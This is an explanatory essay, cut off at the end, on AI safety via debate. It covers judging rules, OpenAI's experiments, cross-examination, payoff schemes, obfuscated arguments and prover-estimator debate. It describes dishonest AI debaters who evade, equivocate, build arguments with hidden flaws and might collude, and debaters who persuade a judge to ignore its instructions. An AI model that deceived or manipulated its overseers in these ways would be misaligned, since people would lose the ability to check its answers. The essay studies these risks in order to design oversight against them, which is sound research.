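Suppose Bob speaks first, says 92 and gives no reasons. Alice says 91 and splits it into 50 and 41. Bob calls her a liar but won't say which figure is wrong. When she objects that he should support his own total, he replies, correctly, that the rule doesn't require him to. Any split would give the judge a chance to catch him in a falsehood, whereas the judge can't tell whether 92 by itself is false.

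The judge can't identify a falsehood on either side, so under the rule the judge decides by honest opinion. A judge who expects the first speaker to be right then chooses Bob. Alice gains nothing from giving checkable reasons, even though she alone took a risk by giving them.

The rule fails because it punishes false statements but not a refusal to make statements the judge can test. Telling the judge to punish silence would not be enough, because Bob could still give useless reasons. Demski worried about circular arguments too long for the debate to expose, chains of reasons that never end, and tactics that delay defeat until time runs out.

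### Believing more when there was more time to object

Christiano replied that what the judge infers from silence should depend on how much of the debate remains. When no time remains, the judge should make a best guess. When time remains and a statement goes unchallenged, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in the remaining time.

This gives the judge a definite rule for the list of numbers. The judge can believe an unchallenged total of two numbers when one split is left, and of four numbers when two splits are left. In general, *N* splits are enough to test a total of 2ᴺ numbers, so three splits cover the whole list.

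Bob can no longer win by keeping quiet. Once Alice says that 91 is 50 plus 41, he must challenge one of these figures or let both stand. If he challenges 41, she splits it into 21 and 20. If he then challenges 20, the judge adds 6 and 14 and finds that she is right. He also cannot save a false claim for the last turn, because an unchallenged claim gets no credit if no time was left to challenge it.

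Christiano thought that the rule also weakens circular arguments. If a chain of reasons hasn't reached anything the judge can check when time runs out, the judge remains uncertain about the last link, and that uncertainty carries back to the original answer. Demski later gave an example in which a debater argues that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. The debater could then defend 2 + 3 = 6 by appealing to 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever. An honest debater can beat this with a complete argument that reaches checkable facts in time, but the rule gives the honest side no such advantage if the true answer has no argument short enough.

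Christiano's rule still depends on an assumption about the debaters. Early in training, a claim may go unchallenged because the opponent doesn't know how to challenge it. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. When two conflicting answers both survive, what the judge may infer is, in Christiano's words, "basically the open research question". He hoped that the judge could build up from safe inferences in short debates to stronger ones in long debates.

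If debate works, a judge who knows that it works will honestly believe whatever the rule recommends, so the judge's honest opinion and the rule will eventually agree. Christiano pointed out that this agreement is a consequence of debate working, not part of the argument that debate works. During training, the judge may have to act as if the debaters were trustworthy before they have shown that they are.

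In July 2020, he didn't think a more precise rule was the bottleneck. OpenAI was telling its judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. If one debater's arguments would support the opposite claim equally well, and the other's were simple enough to settle in the available time, the second, more helpful debater usually won.

That was a sensible priority for experiments with people, because the researchers could notice a loophole and change the rule. It is less reassuring for training, where the search for winning arguments is also a search for loopholes and covers far more debates than anyone can read.

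### The rules that OpenAI tried

The rules Christiano was working with came out of experiments in the second half of 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes these experiments, in which people played all the roles. The debaters argued over short, confusing physics problems, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. The aim was for the judge to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time while spending at most ten minutes on each debate.

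In the first debates, the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. These debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one. The dishonest debater often avoided giving a precise answer. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent claimed not to understand the question and asked a different one. This real evasion is much like Bob's hypothetical refusal to split his total.

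Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by choosing how to approach a problem. They could break it down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. The debate seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this argument than when the honest debater presented an argument and the dishonest debater had to attack it.

The researchers responded by giving both debaters the same jobs and making them argue about progressively narrower claims:

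1. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both simultaneously object to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

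The dishonest debater chose which challenged objection to pursue, so that the experiments would not make the rules look better than they were.

The judge also received an unusual instruction to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. If both debaters agreed on a claim, the judge could take it as true, and a debater caught lying or misleading should lose. In the case of 6 + 14, Bob has made a false claim. Since at least one debater is honest, Alice must be right about 91, and the judge no longer needs to check the rest of the list.

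The assumption is often false during training, when both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't affect optimal play. If the judge prefers complete honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, whatever the judge does when both debaters lie. But they worried that the rule might not reward a debater for becoming slightly less dishonest, which would make honesty hard to learn.

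A commenter gave a partial answer: when two liars debate, the more blatant one will tend to get caught first, so lying less earns some reward. The size of that reward depends on how strict the judge is about side issues, since a cornered liar will say that the point never mattered. Demski still disliked asking judges to pretend that debaters are honest when, statistically, they aren't. He wanted a rule that let the judge give an honest opinion throughout training.

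### What a concession tells the judge

When a debate ended early because no challenged objections were left, the judges had to assume that any conceded objection was more likely than not valid and that no other claim had an obvious flaw. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this was wrong.

Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if she concedes an objection, because it does little harm to her case. If she challenges it, the whole debate will depend on it, and her chance of winning falls to 80%. She should therefore concede, but the judge will then assume that the objection was probably valid, even though the debater would probably have defeated it.

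A better rule would have to account for the debaters' strategies. But those strategies depend on what the judge will infer from a concession, so neither the rule nor the strategies can be settled first. Barnes and colleagues had no solution to this problem.

If the last round decides everything, the honest debater can also lose the whole debate through one mistake. If Alice wrongly challenged Bob's figure of 50, the judge would find it correct, and Bob would win the debate with 92. Christiano said in July 2020 that OpenAI had started using a different version, in which the debaters return to the original question after settling a side dispute. They can then make new arguments or concede, and a debater who made an indefensible claim about the main question is eventually penalized for it, even after winning the side dispute.

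### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Recursion also exposed the problem that a short claim can have several meanings. In the iceberg debate, a debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air or only the remaining ice. The debater could say it meant only the ice when the opponent questioned whether the displacement increased, then go back to counting the air when the opponent questioned whether the water would spill over.

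Bob can do something similar with the second half of the list. He says that one pair of numbers adds up to 21 and that the other pair does too. Whichever pair Alice challenges, he says he meant 8 and 13, which do add up to 21, so the judge sees a correct sum and Alice's objection fails.

The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters are ambiguous too. OpenAI therefore let debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. The debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

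Before choosing a pair to challenge, Alice would ask a copy of Bob which numbers he meant by "the other pair". If the copy names 6 and 14, she quotes the answer and challenges the sum. If it names 8 and 13, she challenges the first pair instead. If different copies give different answers, she can show the judge that Bob has no consistent argument.

Barnes and colleagues give an example in which a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" excludes 5, the only prime in that range is 7, so the second count is wrong. If it includes 5, both counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. Once the debater has to choose a meaning, the opponent knows whether to attack the second count or the addition.

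In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The proof requires each debater to know how copies of the other would answer. Barnes and colleagues also found cross-examination promising in several practical cases, but they didn't rule out a strategy that could defeat it, which would probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

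People can't be copied, so the researchers devised substitutes for copying a debater. In one, if a debater gives an unexpected answer under cross-examination, the debate returns to the earlier round and the debater is committed to that answer. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. In another, which they hadn't tried, each debater has a partner who sees the debate only up to the relevant point and answers the same question separately.

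Barnes and colleagues were also concerned about what AI debaters would learn from cross-examination. A debater benefits from giving answers that its own copies will match but that its opponent, also a copy, can't predict. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams, in which teammates must choose the same move but have no secret way of agreeing on it. They thought the game probably has no equilibrium. If so, cross-examination weakens the usual argument for debate, which relies on there being an honest equilibrium.

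### Which answers the debaters defend, and who goes first

A rule for weighing arguments can still fail if the judge can guess the winner from the format. For example, if debaters choose their answers in turn, the judge may learn to trust whoever goes first. Having them choose at the same time removes this advantage, but two copies of one network may often give the same answer, which leaves them nothing to argue about. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that standard machine learning techniques would probably solve this. The trainers could draw new answers until they differ, or reward variety and gradually remove that reward. Demski replied that the network might learn to ignore any added randomness, and that agreement doesn't show that the answers are good. He later accepted that some version of Shah's idea would probably work.

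Kosoy had assumed a yes/no question with assigned sides, where the order of answers reveals nothing. Demski said this greatly reduced his problems with honest opinion. Assigning sides also changes the aim of training. Because one debater always has to argue for a falsehood, the aim is for the debate to expose the false side, not for both debaters to tell the truth.

Yes/no questions don't suit every subject. A debater who must say yes or no can't answer "it depends" or point out a mistake in the question, and many useful answers do one of these. Demski passed on a colleague's warning that such debates might turn into arguments about what the question means. Scott Garrabrant, also an alignment researcher, suggested getting open-ended advice from a yes/no question by asking "Should I eat for dinner whatever you think I should eat?" One of the OpenAI researchers was unsure how this would fit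 with cross-examination, which settles the meaning of a question by asking what its author meant.

Another option is to let one debater choose first without telling the judge which one. The debaters might still reveal the order. Alice could argue that 92 looks like an answer picked to be close to 91. A transparency tool that let the debaters inspect each other's internal computations would undermine this way of keeping the judge impartial, because one debater might prove that the other had seen its answer.

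Kosoy suggested separating the systems that choose the answers from the systems that argue. Two systems propose answers. A coin toss that only they see makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. Two other systems then argue for the answers without knowing the result. The proponent's reward rises with the judge's belief in its answer, and the opponent's reward falls by the same amount. Because the debaters can see each other's computations but not those of the systems that proposed the answers, they cannot prove which one was the proponent.

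Garrabrant proposed a larger change, in which the two sides defend answers to unrelated questions and the judge decides which side did better. The two sides could then no longer give the same answer by accident. Demski thought this solved his problem completely, whereas Kosoy thought it left the biased judge in place. Shah argued that it also makes the comparison harder, because comparing two answers to one question is easier than comparing a claim about irrigation with a claim about arithmetic.

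### Paying for degrees of belief

The judge doesn't have to name a winner. Kosoy proposed that the judge state a probability *p*₁ that the first debater's answer is right and a probability *p*₂ that the second debater's is. The first debater receives *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the second receives *p*₂ − *p*₁. If the judge gives 91 a probability of 0.7 and 92 a probability of 0.2, Alice gets 0.5 and Bob gets −0.5. (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also asked its judges for probabilities.)

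This payoff makes better use of the judge's honest opinion than a simple vote does. A judge who is almost undecided can say so, and a slight preference doesn't give either debater a full win or loss. But the payoff also reflects the judge's ignorance. Suppose both debaters are still poor at addition, and Alice exposes a mistake that lowers the judge's belief in Bob's total from 0.05 to 0.01. She gains only 0.04 for doing exactly what the trainers want her to learn.

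If both debaters say 91, both get zero. Demski objected that this provides no training signal, and wanted the game to push debaters towards different answers. Kosoy replied that zero is the middle of a range from −1 to 1, so a learning system can still gain by finding something better. But she accepted that debaters who agree have no incentive to find flaws in each other's answers. She also noticed that as the answers improve, the judge may get used to giving high probabilities and stop examining the arguments. This wouldn't happen if the debaters were assigned yes and no sides, because the judge would have no reason to favour either side in advance.

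### Scoring every turn

Every payoff so far depends on the final verdict, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. A debater who is losing therefore has no reason to stop lying. If Alice has refuted Bob's 92, he loses by conceding, so he may as well try another lie that has even a small chance of working.

In a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposed scoring the debate turn by turn to make conceding worthwhile. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new argument as if it would go unanswered. If the new argument seems to defeat the previous one, its author gets 1 point and the other debater loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. The points add up over the debate.

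Suppose that the debate stops after each turn with probability 0.1. Bob can tell a lie that will convince the judge at first, but Alice will always refute it if the debate continues. The lie earns him 1 point immediately and costs him 2 points with probability 0.9, so its expected value is

1 − 2(0.9) = −0.8

He does better to concede and get zero. If the penalty were only 1 point, the lie would be worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and he would do better to lie. If the debate has probability *p* of stopping before Alice can answer, the penalty has to be more than 1/(1 − *p*) to make lying worse than conceding, so a penalty of 2 is enough as long as *p* is below one half.

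Since earlier points still count, Bob faces the same choice on every turn, however badly he has done so far. Training can also concentrate on one statement and the reply to it. Demski saw another possible advantage. If researchers could detect lying inside a network, they could punish it in both debaters, because neither has to lie in this game. In ordinary debate, the side with the worse answer is supposed to lie, so this punishment might stop that side from learning to debate at all.

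The calculation assumes that Alice always refutes the lie. If she refutes it with probability *r* whenever the debate continues, the lie earns Bob 1 − 1.8*r* points on average, which is positive when *r* is below 5/9. Likewise, Alice loses points on average by refuting the lie if Bob can answer with another convincing lie more than 5/9 of the time. The penalty that discourages a liar from continuing can therefore also discourage an honest debater from exposing a lie.

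### Why the payoffs might have to stay zero-sum

Kovařík (2020), in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, had already argued that debaters should have completely opposed interests. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's answer that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but will keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

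Suppose the debaters are evenly matched, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so that staying silent about the flaw is worth 0 on average. Mentioning it has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, and otherwise raises the chance of winning to 55%. If confusion counts as a draw, mentioning the flaw is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09. If confusion counts as a loss for both debaters, it is worth 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01. A rule that penalises confusing debates might well improve a discussion between people, but here it would lead the debater to hide a fatal flaw.

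Kovařík generalised from this example. When the debaters' rewards don't cancel out, the debaters can increase or waste their combined reward, and they may have to choose between protecting it and exposing each other's mistakes.

Demski thought the example was mainly an argument against penalties for confusion, but he accepted that the general point applied to his own game. When every argument has some convincing reply, his scoring resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2. Both sides then have good reason to stop early. An honest debate also ends early, because there is nothing to object to, so the honest outcome is hard to recognise. Stopping early also gives the system little practice at exposing lies.

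Demski responded to the suggestion that debaters might collude by saying that it treats the training process too much like a person. A system trained only on the immediate result of each statement should learn to score the point, even if both sides would gain from holding back. But he conceded that a network might develop its own goals and collude because of them, and that preventing this would require other methods.

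### Demski's concession

Shah persuaded Demski that the new payoffs solved very little. If every argument, honest or dishonest, has a reply that convinces the judge, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. Under Demski's payoffs, the first debater could then lie and the second could concede, because the first could answer an honest refutation with another successful lie. No other scoring rule based on the judge's reactions could make honesty the only equilibrium either.

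If some honest arguments have no convincing dishonest reply, and debates are long enough to reach them, ordinary zero-sum scoring already favours honesty, because the honest debater eventually makes one of those arguments. Demski's scoring would be useful only in a narrow range of cases between these two, and he agreed that the situation "would have to be pretty weird". He added a note to the essay conceding that it gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum payoffs.

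The exchange shows that a payoff scheme can do little to help a judge who can be argued out of any conclusion. Awarding points can make debaters try harder to produce whatever convinces the judge, but it can't ensure that there are honest arguments liars are unable to answer. Whether such arguments exist depends on the judge and the subject.

Demski still thought training might produce honest debaters. Convincing lies might exist for every argument but be harder to find than honest replies, so debaters would learn to be honest first. Lying would then help an honest debater only if it learned all the skills of lying at once. He thought it would be hard to gain confidence in the assumptions behind this, and setting out the argument made him somewhat less confident in debate.

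## What the judge should do with flaws that nobody can locate

Christiano's rule lets the judge believe a claim if the other debater had time to challenge it and didn't. This works for the sum of a list of numbers because Alice can add up each half and see which one Bob got wrong. On other questions, she may be sure that his conclusion is false but not know which part of his argument to challenge.

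OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem in debates about physics. Structured rules and cross-examination had made it harder for a dishonest debater to be evasive or ambiguous. But *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) explains that the debater could still build an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong somewhere without knowing where. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

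Prime numbers give a simpler example. A quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them, and for some numbers nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose Alice and Bob have both run the test on the product of two huge primes, and Bob says the number is prime anyway. He divides the range that must contain the smaller factor into 100 parts and claims that each part contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Alice would have to factor the number to know which.

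Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. Alice could probably convince the judge that finding a factor is very hard, so her failure to find one proves little. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where nothing so obvious showed who was lying.

They also described a general way to construct such arguments. Bob picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true and would support his answer if it were. He asserts the claim and the step from it to his answer. In formal logic, exactly one of these two statements is false whenever his answer is false, but nobody knows which. He then defends each statement in the same way. After seven rounds he has 128 statements, only one of them false, so each has a better than 99% chance of being true.

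### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Bob's argument has 100 steps, his conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Each step stands for a long argument of its own, so the debaters have time to settle only one. The judge never makes a mistake about that step. Alice knows that the conclusion is false, but the most she can say against any particular step is that it has a 1% chance of being false.

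In a recursive debate, Alice has to challenge one step. She picks the false one 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge correctly finds that the step is true, and Bob wins.

The judge could instead reject any long argument if the opponent insists that it contains a flaw. Bob then loses, but so does Alice whenever she needs 100 steps to defend a true answer, because Bob can insist, just as she did, that one of the steps is false and that he doesn't know which. Suppose the judge sees 500 flawed long arguments and 500 sound ones.

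| Judging rule | 500 arguments with no false step | 500 arguments with one false step | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the challenged step is false | Accepts 500 | Accepts 495 | 495 |
| Reject long arguments that the opponent disputes | Rejects 500 | Rejects 500 | 500 |

A judge who checks only one of the 100 steps would do about as well by tossing a coin, because 99% of the bad arguments also pass the check. If the step passes, a judge who started out undecided should be only 50.3% confident in the argument. To catch 90% of the bad arguments, the judge would have to check 90 steps.

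Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would let a judge recognise obfuscated arguments. Bob's argument doesn't reflect how he reached his answer, but an honest expert's argument may not either, because the expert has to replace intuitions with steps that a layperson can follow. Bob's argument is also long and depends on every step, but the same was true of some honest arguments. They mapped out two honest arguments and had around 30 statements for each, with less than half of the argument written down. To side with the honest debater on the final statements, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

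Alice could try to shift the debate to Bob's argument itself, saying that nobody could find a flaw in an argument like this even if it had one. The researchers agreed with a commenter that this was the obvious next step. But her only reason might be that, after many physics problems, one approach feels cleaner to her than another, and she may be unable to justify that feeling to the judge.

The PSPACE theorem doesn't rule out any of this, because its debaters have unlimited computing power and would find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a flaw by searching at random, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

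It is less clear how often AI debaters would use obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later said, in a comment on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Writing out every step

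Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in terms the judge can follow, then attack passages from each other's arguments. The researchers replied that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write down.

Doubly-efficient debate is a formal version of this idea. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent a task as a list of *T* steps, some of which require a human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. As in the later protocol for logic gates, Bob writes out the result of every step, Alice points to one that he got wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

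They prove that the honest debater can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on *T*. The result uses cross-examination, which here means that the judge needn't read the whole argument.

Suppose that each of Bob's 100 steps expands into 10,000 smaller ones that a person could check. If one of these million small steps is false, Alice can find it, since a machine can feasibly check them all, and show it to the judge. If Bob's argument is sound, she has no false step to show, and she loses. The judge only has to decide whether one small step is right, instead of whether to trust a long argument.

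The proof also covers judgements that people disagree about. Suppose Bob is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and he leaves one out because of its methods. He has to state what proportion of people would call the study flawed, say three quarters. If Alice disputes this, a sample of people judge the study, and Bob wins if the proportion who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. In this version the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure.

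When human judgements vary, the final answer must not depend too heavily on small changes in them. If the answer can shift by up to *K* times the change in the judgements, the number of judgements needed grows with *K*². An average of many people's answers has a low *K*, but whether an odd number of people said yes has a high *K*, because one changed answer reverses the result. Even when *K* is 1, the numbers in the paper imply about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

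A larger obstacle is that the debaters still have to write everything out in terms a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this human-checkable version can be far too long to produce even if the AI system's own reasoning is short. If the system needs 10,000 steps and the length of the human-checkable version grows with the cube of that number, that version has a trillion steps. The debaters would have to go back to exploring one path through the argument, and Bob could obfuscate again.

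Alice and Bob also have to predict accurately what people would say about each step. The theory defines the right answer by human judgement, so it offers no protection if people are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) keeps the general setting but studies protocols with one AI system and no opponent.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to recursive debate but no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks an argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, and the prover then has to find a mistake in those estimates. In the version revised in July 2026, the debate works as follows:

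1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw comes out as yes with that probability. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a small starting reward.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
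5. A random draw from those probabilities selects one combination, and a fixed formula determines whether the current claim would then be true. The prover gains if this result differs from the earlier estimate in the predicted direction, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters repeat steps 3 to 5.
7. When the claims are simple enough, the prover says whether the last estimate is too high or too low, and the judge decides whether the last claim is true.

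If the estimate was *p*, the result is *z* (1 for true and 0 for false), and *s* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", the prover's reward is

*w* × *s* × (*z* − *p*)

and the estimator's is the negative of that. The weight *w* is 1 when the judge decides, and each earlier round counts for less by a factor *ρ*, which the designers choose. After *d* splits, the starting reward is therefore 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1).

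Suppose Bob, as the prover, presents his 100 steps. Alice, as the estimator, gives his conclusion a probability of 0. She then says that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. These estimates are consistent, so Bob gains nothing in step 5. He has to pick a step, each of which Alice considers 99% likely. If he says that this is too low, his expected reward is

0.99 × (1 − 0.99) + 0.01 × (0 − 0.99) = 0

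Saying it is too high also earns him zero on average. He could gain only if he knew more than Alice about where the flaw is. In an ordinary recursive debate, the same argument would win 99% of the time.

The paper's main theorem generalises this result. For any prover strategy, including obfuscation, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can hardly distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. With this estimator, the prover's average reward is at most the starting reward multiplied by the proportion of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error.

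The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound grows with 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Bob's 100 steps would have to come in several small splits. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, and it constructs one using the true answers, which nobody has during training.

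Irving said in a reply to a comment that the debaters must also know roughly the same things, as copies of one model would. A prover much stronger than the estimator could hide a flaw that it knew about.

### Arguments that are too fragile

The same numbers cause trouble for an honest prover. Suppose Alice is the prover, all 100 of her steps are true, and Bob is the estimator. He gives her conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one step is false. She can catch him only at the end, when the judge confirms a step that he called 99% likely, and her reward for this is just 0.01. Bob's denial of her conclusion deprives her of the starting reward, which is 1/*ρ*² after one split. If *ρ* is 4, this is 0.0625, so Bob benefits from lying. If *ρ* is 100, it is 0.0001, so he no longer benefits, but the reward for a correct answer is tiny.

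Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover has a stable argument. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × ε

For Alice's 100 steps, *ρ* has to be 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false. Now suppose she claims that most of twelve studies found a drug effective, because eight of them did. She loses the majority only if at least two of the eight are wrong. The probability of this is at most 4ε, however the errors are related, so *ρ* can be 4.

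If the prover has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, it can earn at least the starting reward on average by being honest, whatever the estimator does. The paper combines this with the limit on what a dishonest prover can earn to derive a guarantee about training. The guarantee assumes an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover's strategy, and the prover chooses its strategy knowing this. If *ρ* is 4 and the debate has three splits, the prover then answers more than 95% of questions correctly, as long as each of the two assumptions fails on at most about 1 question in 25,600.

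An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main proof. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error.

Honest provers who have only unstable arguments lose, just as liars do, because the debate can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. In effect, debate rules out unstable arguments rather than long ones.

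Barnes admired the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and she thought the protocol didn't provide one for her original examples. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the UK AISI safety case, thought the result should be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. Pfau's point is fair for anyone who feared that obfuscation would reward liars. But Barnes seems right about arguments in which every step is essential. For these, *ρ* is as large as the number of subclaims, so by the paper's estimate, developers need about as many debates to get a useful training signal as they would if the opponent challenged steps at random.

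Barnes still hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would quickly find a flaw if one existed, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. Nobody knows whether most other questions have stable arguments.

In the theorem, the judge decides only the last claim, and that verdict counts as the truth. The fixed formula determines whether the subclaims support the larger claim. But a debate in ordinary language has no such formula. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving instead have the judge decide in each round whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. A person might have to say whether 90% confidence in each piece of evidence justifies 95% confidence in the conclusion, which is much harder than checking the sum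 6 + 14.

### Experiments on the two protocols

The paper on doubly-efficient debate offers proofs but no training experiments. Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, as both prover and estimator. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and updated the prover once for every five estimator updates.

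Neither debater clearly learned its role. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and its behaviour barely changed. The largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds, and its results were no more encouraging. In a sample debate from the middle-sized model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

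Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not just to model size. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because models that can't break a claim into relevant parts are weak evidence of how a capable prover would respond to the rewards. Guan and Hou themselves say the results don't refute the protocol. They also kept the debates shallow and didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, so their study doesn't show whether the protocol discourages obfuscation in practice.

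Experiments with people would need a different design from most of the recent ones. Irving said in 2025 that studies since the original debate paper had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments, and he wanted datasets built for detecting them. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. She argued that showing a statistically significant improvement over a baseline takes many examples, so researchers end up making each one cheap and shallow.

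## Whether a judge will keep to the rule under persuasion

A judging rule affects training only if the judge applies it. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Joe Collman doubts that judges always will. He first asked what instructions the judge should receive, much as Demski had in July 2020, but then decided that the real question was how the judge would act. His answer was "however the debaters are able to persuade the judge to act".

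He argues that the judge may hear a balanced debate, come to believe only true statements and know which answer is right, and still vote for the other one on purpose. This is a different failure from missing a flaw or falling for a trick.

### Why good advice could beat the right answer

The argument is about judges who care about consequences, in the sense that they choose whatever they think will turn out best. It has five steps:

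1. For such a judge, the implicit question in every debate is which verdict would be best for the world by the judge's own values.
2. Once enough is at stake, the judge acts on that question and not on the instruction to pick the better answer.
3. With optimal debaters, a great deal is always at stake, because the best information they could offer is enormously valuable if it comes in time.
4. That information will usually have nothing to do with the question somebody happened to ask.
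5. A debater can persuade the judge to reward it because of what the reward will teach the debaters to do in future.

Optimal debaters will therefore usually ignore the question. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice answers "4". Bob instead describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that rewarding this answer would be best for the world. The judge is instructed to select the response that best answers the question, but Collman expects Bob to win anyway.

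Bob might not even be breaking Irving and colleagues' original rule, which lets a useful remark win without supporting the better answer. Alice's remark about the prescription won this way. A stricter instruction would prevent this, but the judge would still have the same reason to disregard instructions.

Bob could write "4" first and then give his advice. That takes only one character here, but answering a question about irrigation might take a full page. If answers have a maximum length, every line Bob writes about irrigation leaves less room for something more valuable. Collman guesses that optimal debaters wouldn't directly answer most questions.

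### What the judge gains by voting for Bob

The judge can use Bob's advice even if Alice wins, because it is already in the transcript. A reader of the post made this point, saying they would probably pick "4" as the correct answer but be very interested in the other one. Collman agreed that the judge can use both answers. The verdict matters because it affects later debates. A vote for Alice trains the debaters to answer trivial questions directly, while a vote for Bob trains them to volunteer whatever is most important.

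Collman compared this to a building on fire. The question-setters, judge and debaters are all inside, and the question is when to have lunch. Alice persuades the judge that there is a fire and that there are other serious dangers. Bob says that one o'clock would be best. Most judges would want to encourage more warnings like Alice's, and would need no elaborate theory to justify voting for her. Collman thinks that people who would still favour "one o'clock" are very rare, and that their values should not have much influence.

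The fire example makes the case look easier than it usually would be, because the judge can verify a fire quickly and nobody would want to wait for the next question to hear about it. With most advice, the judge could follow the rule now and ask for the valuable information next week, through a more careful process. Collman replies that delay does great harm. By his very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars a second permanently out of reach, and each second of delay in reducing the risk of human extinction loses far more than that in expectation. The problem arises even if the judge rejects this argument, as long as a capable debater can find another that the judge accepts. For example, a judge who favours caution might still prefer a suggestion for making debate safer to the answer to 2 + 2.

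He is more than 99% confident that this is an issue for optimal play before human judges who care about consequences, but only 70% confident that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that developers can't safely ignore the problem.

### What the debaters would then be training on

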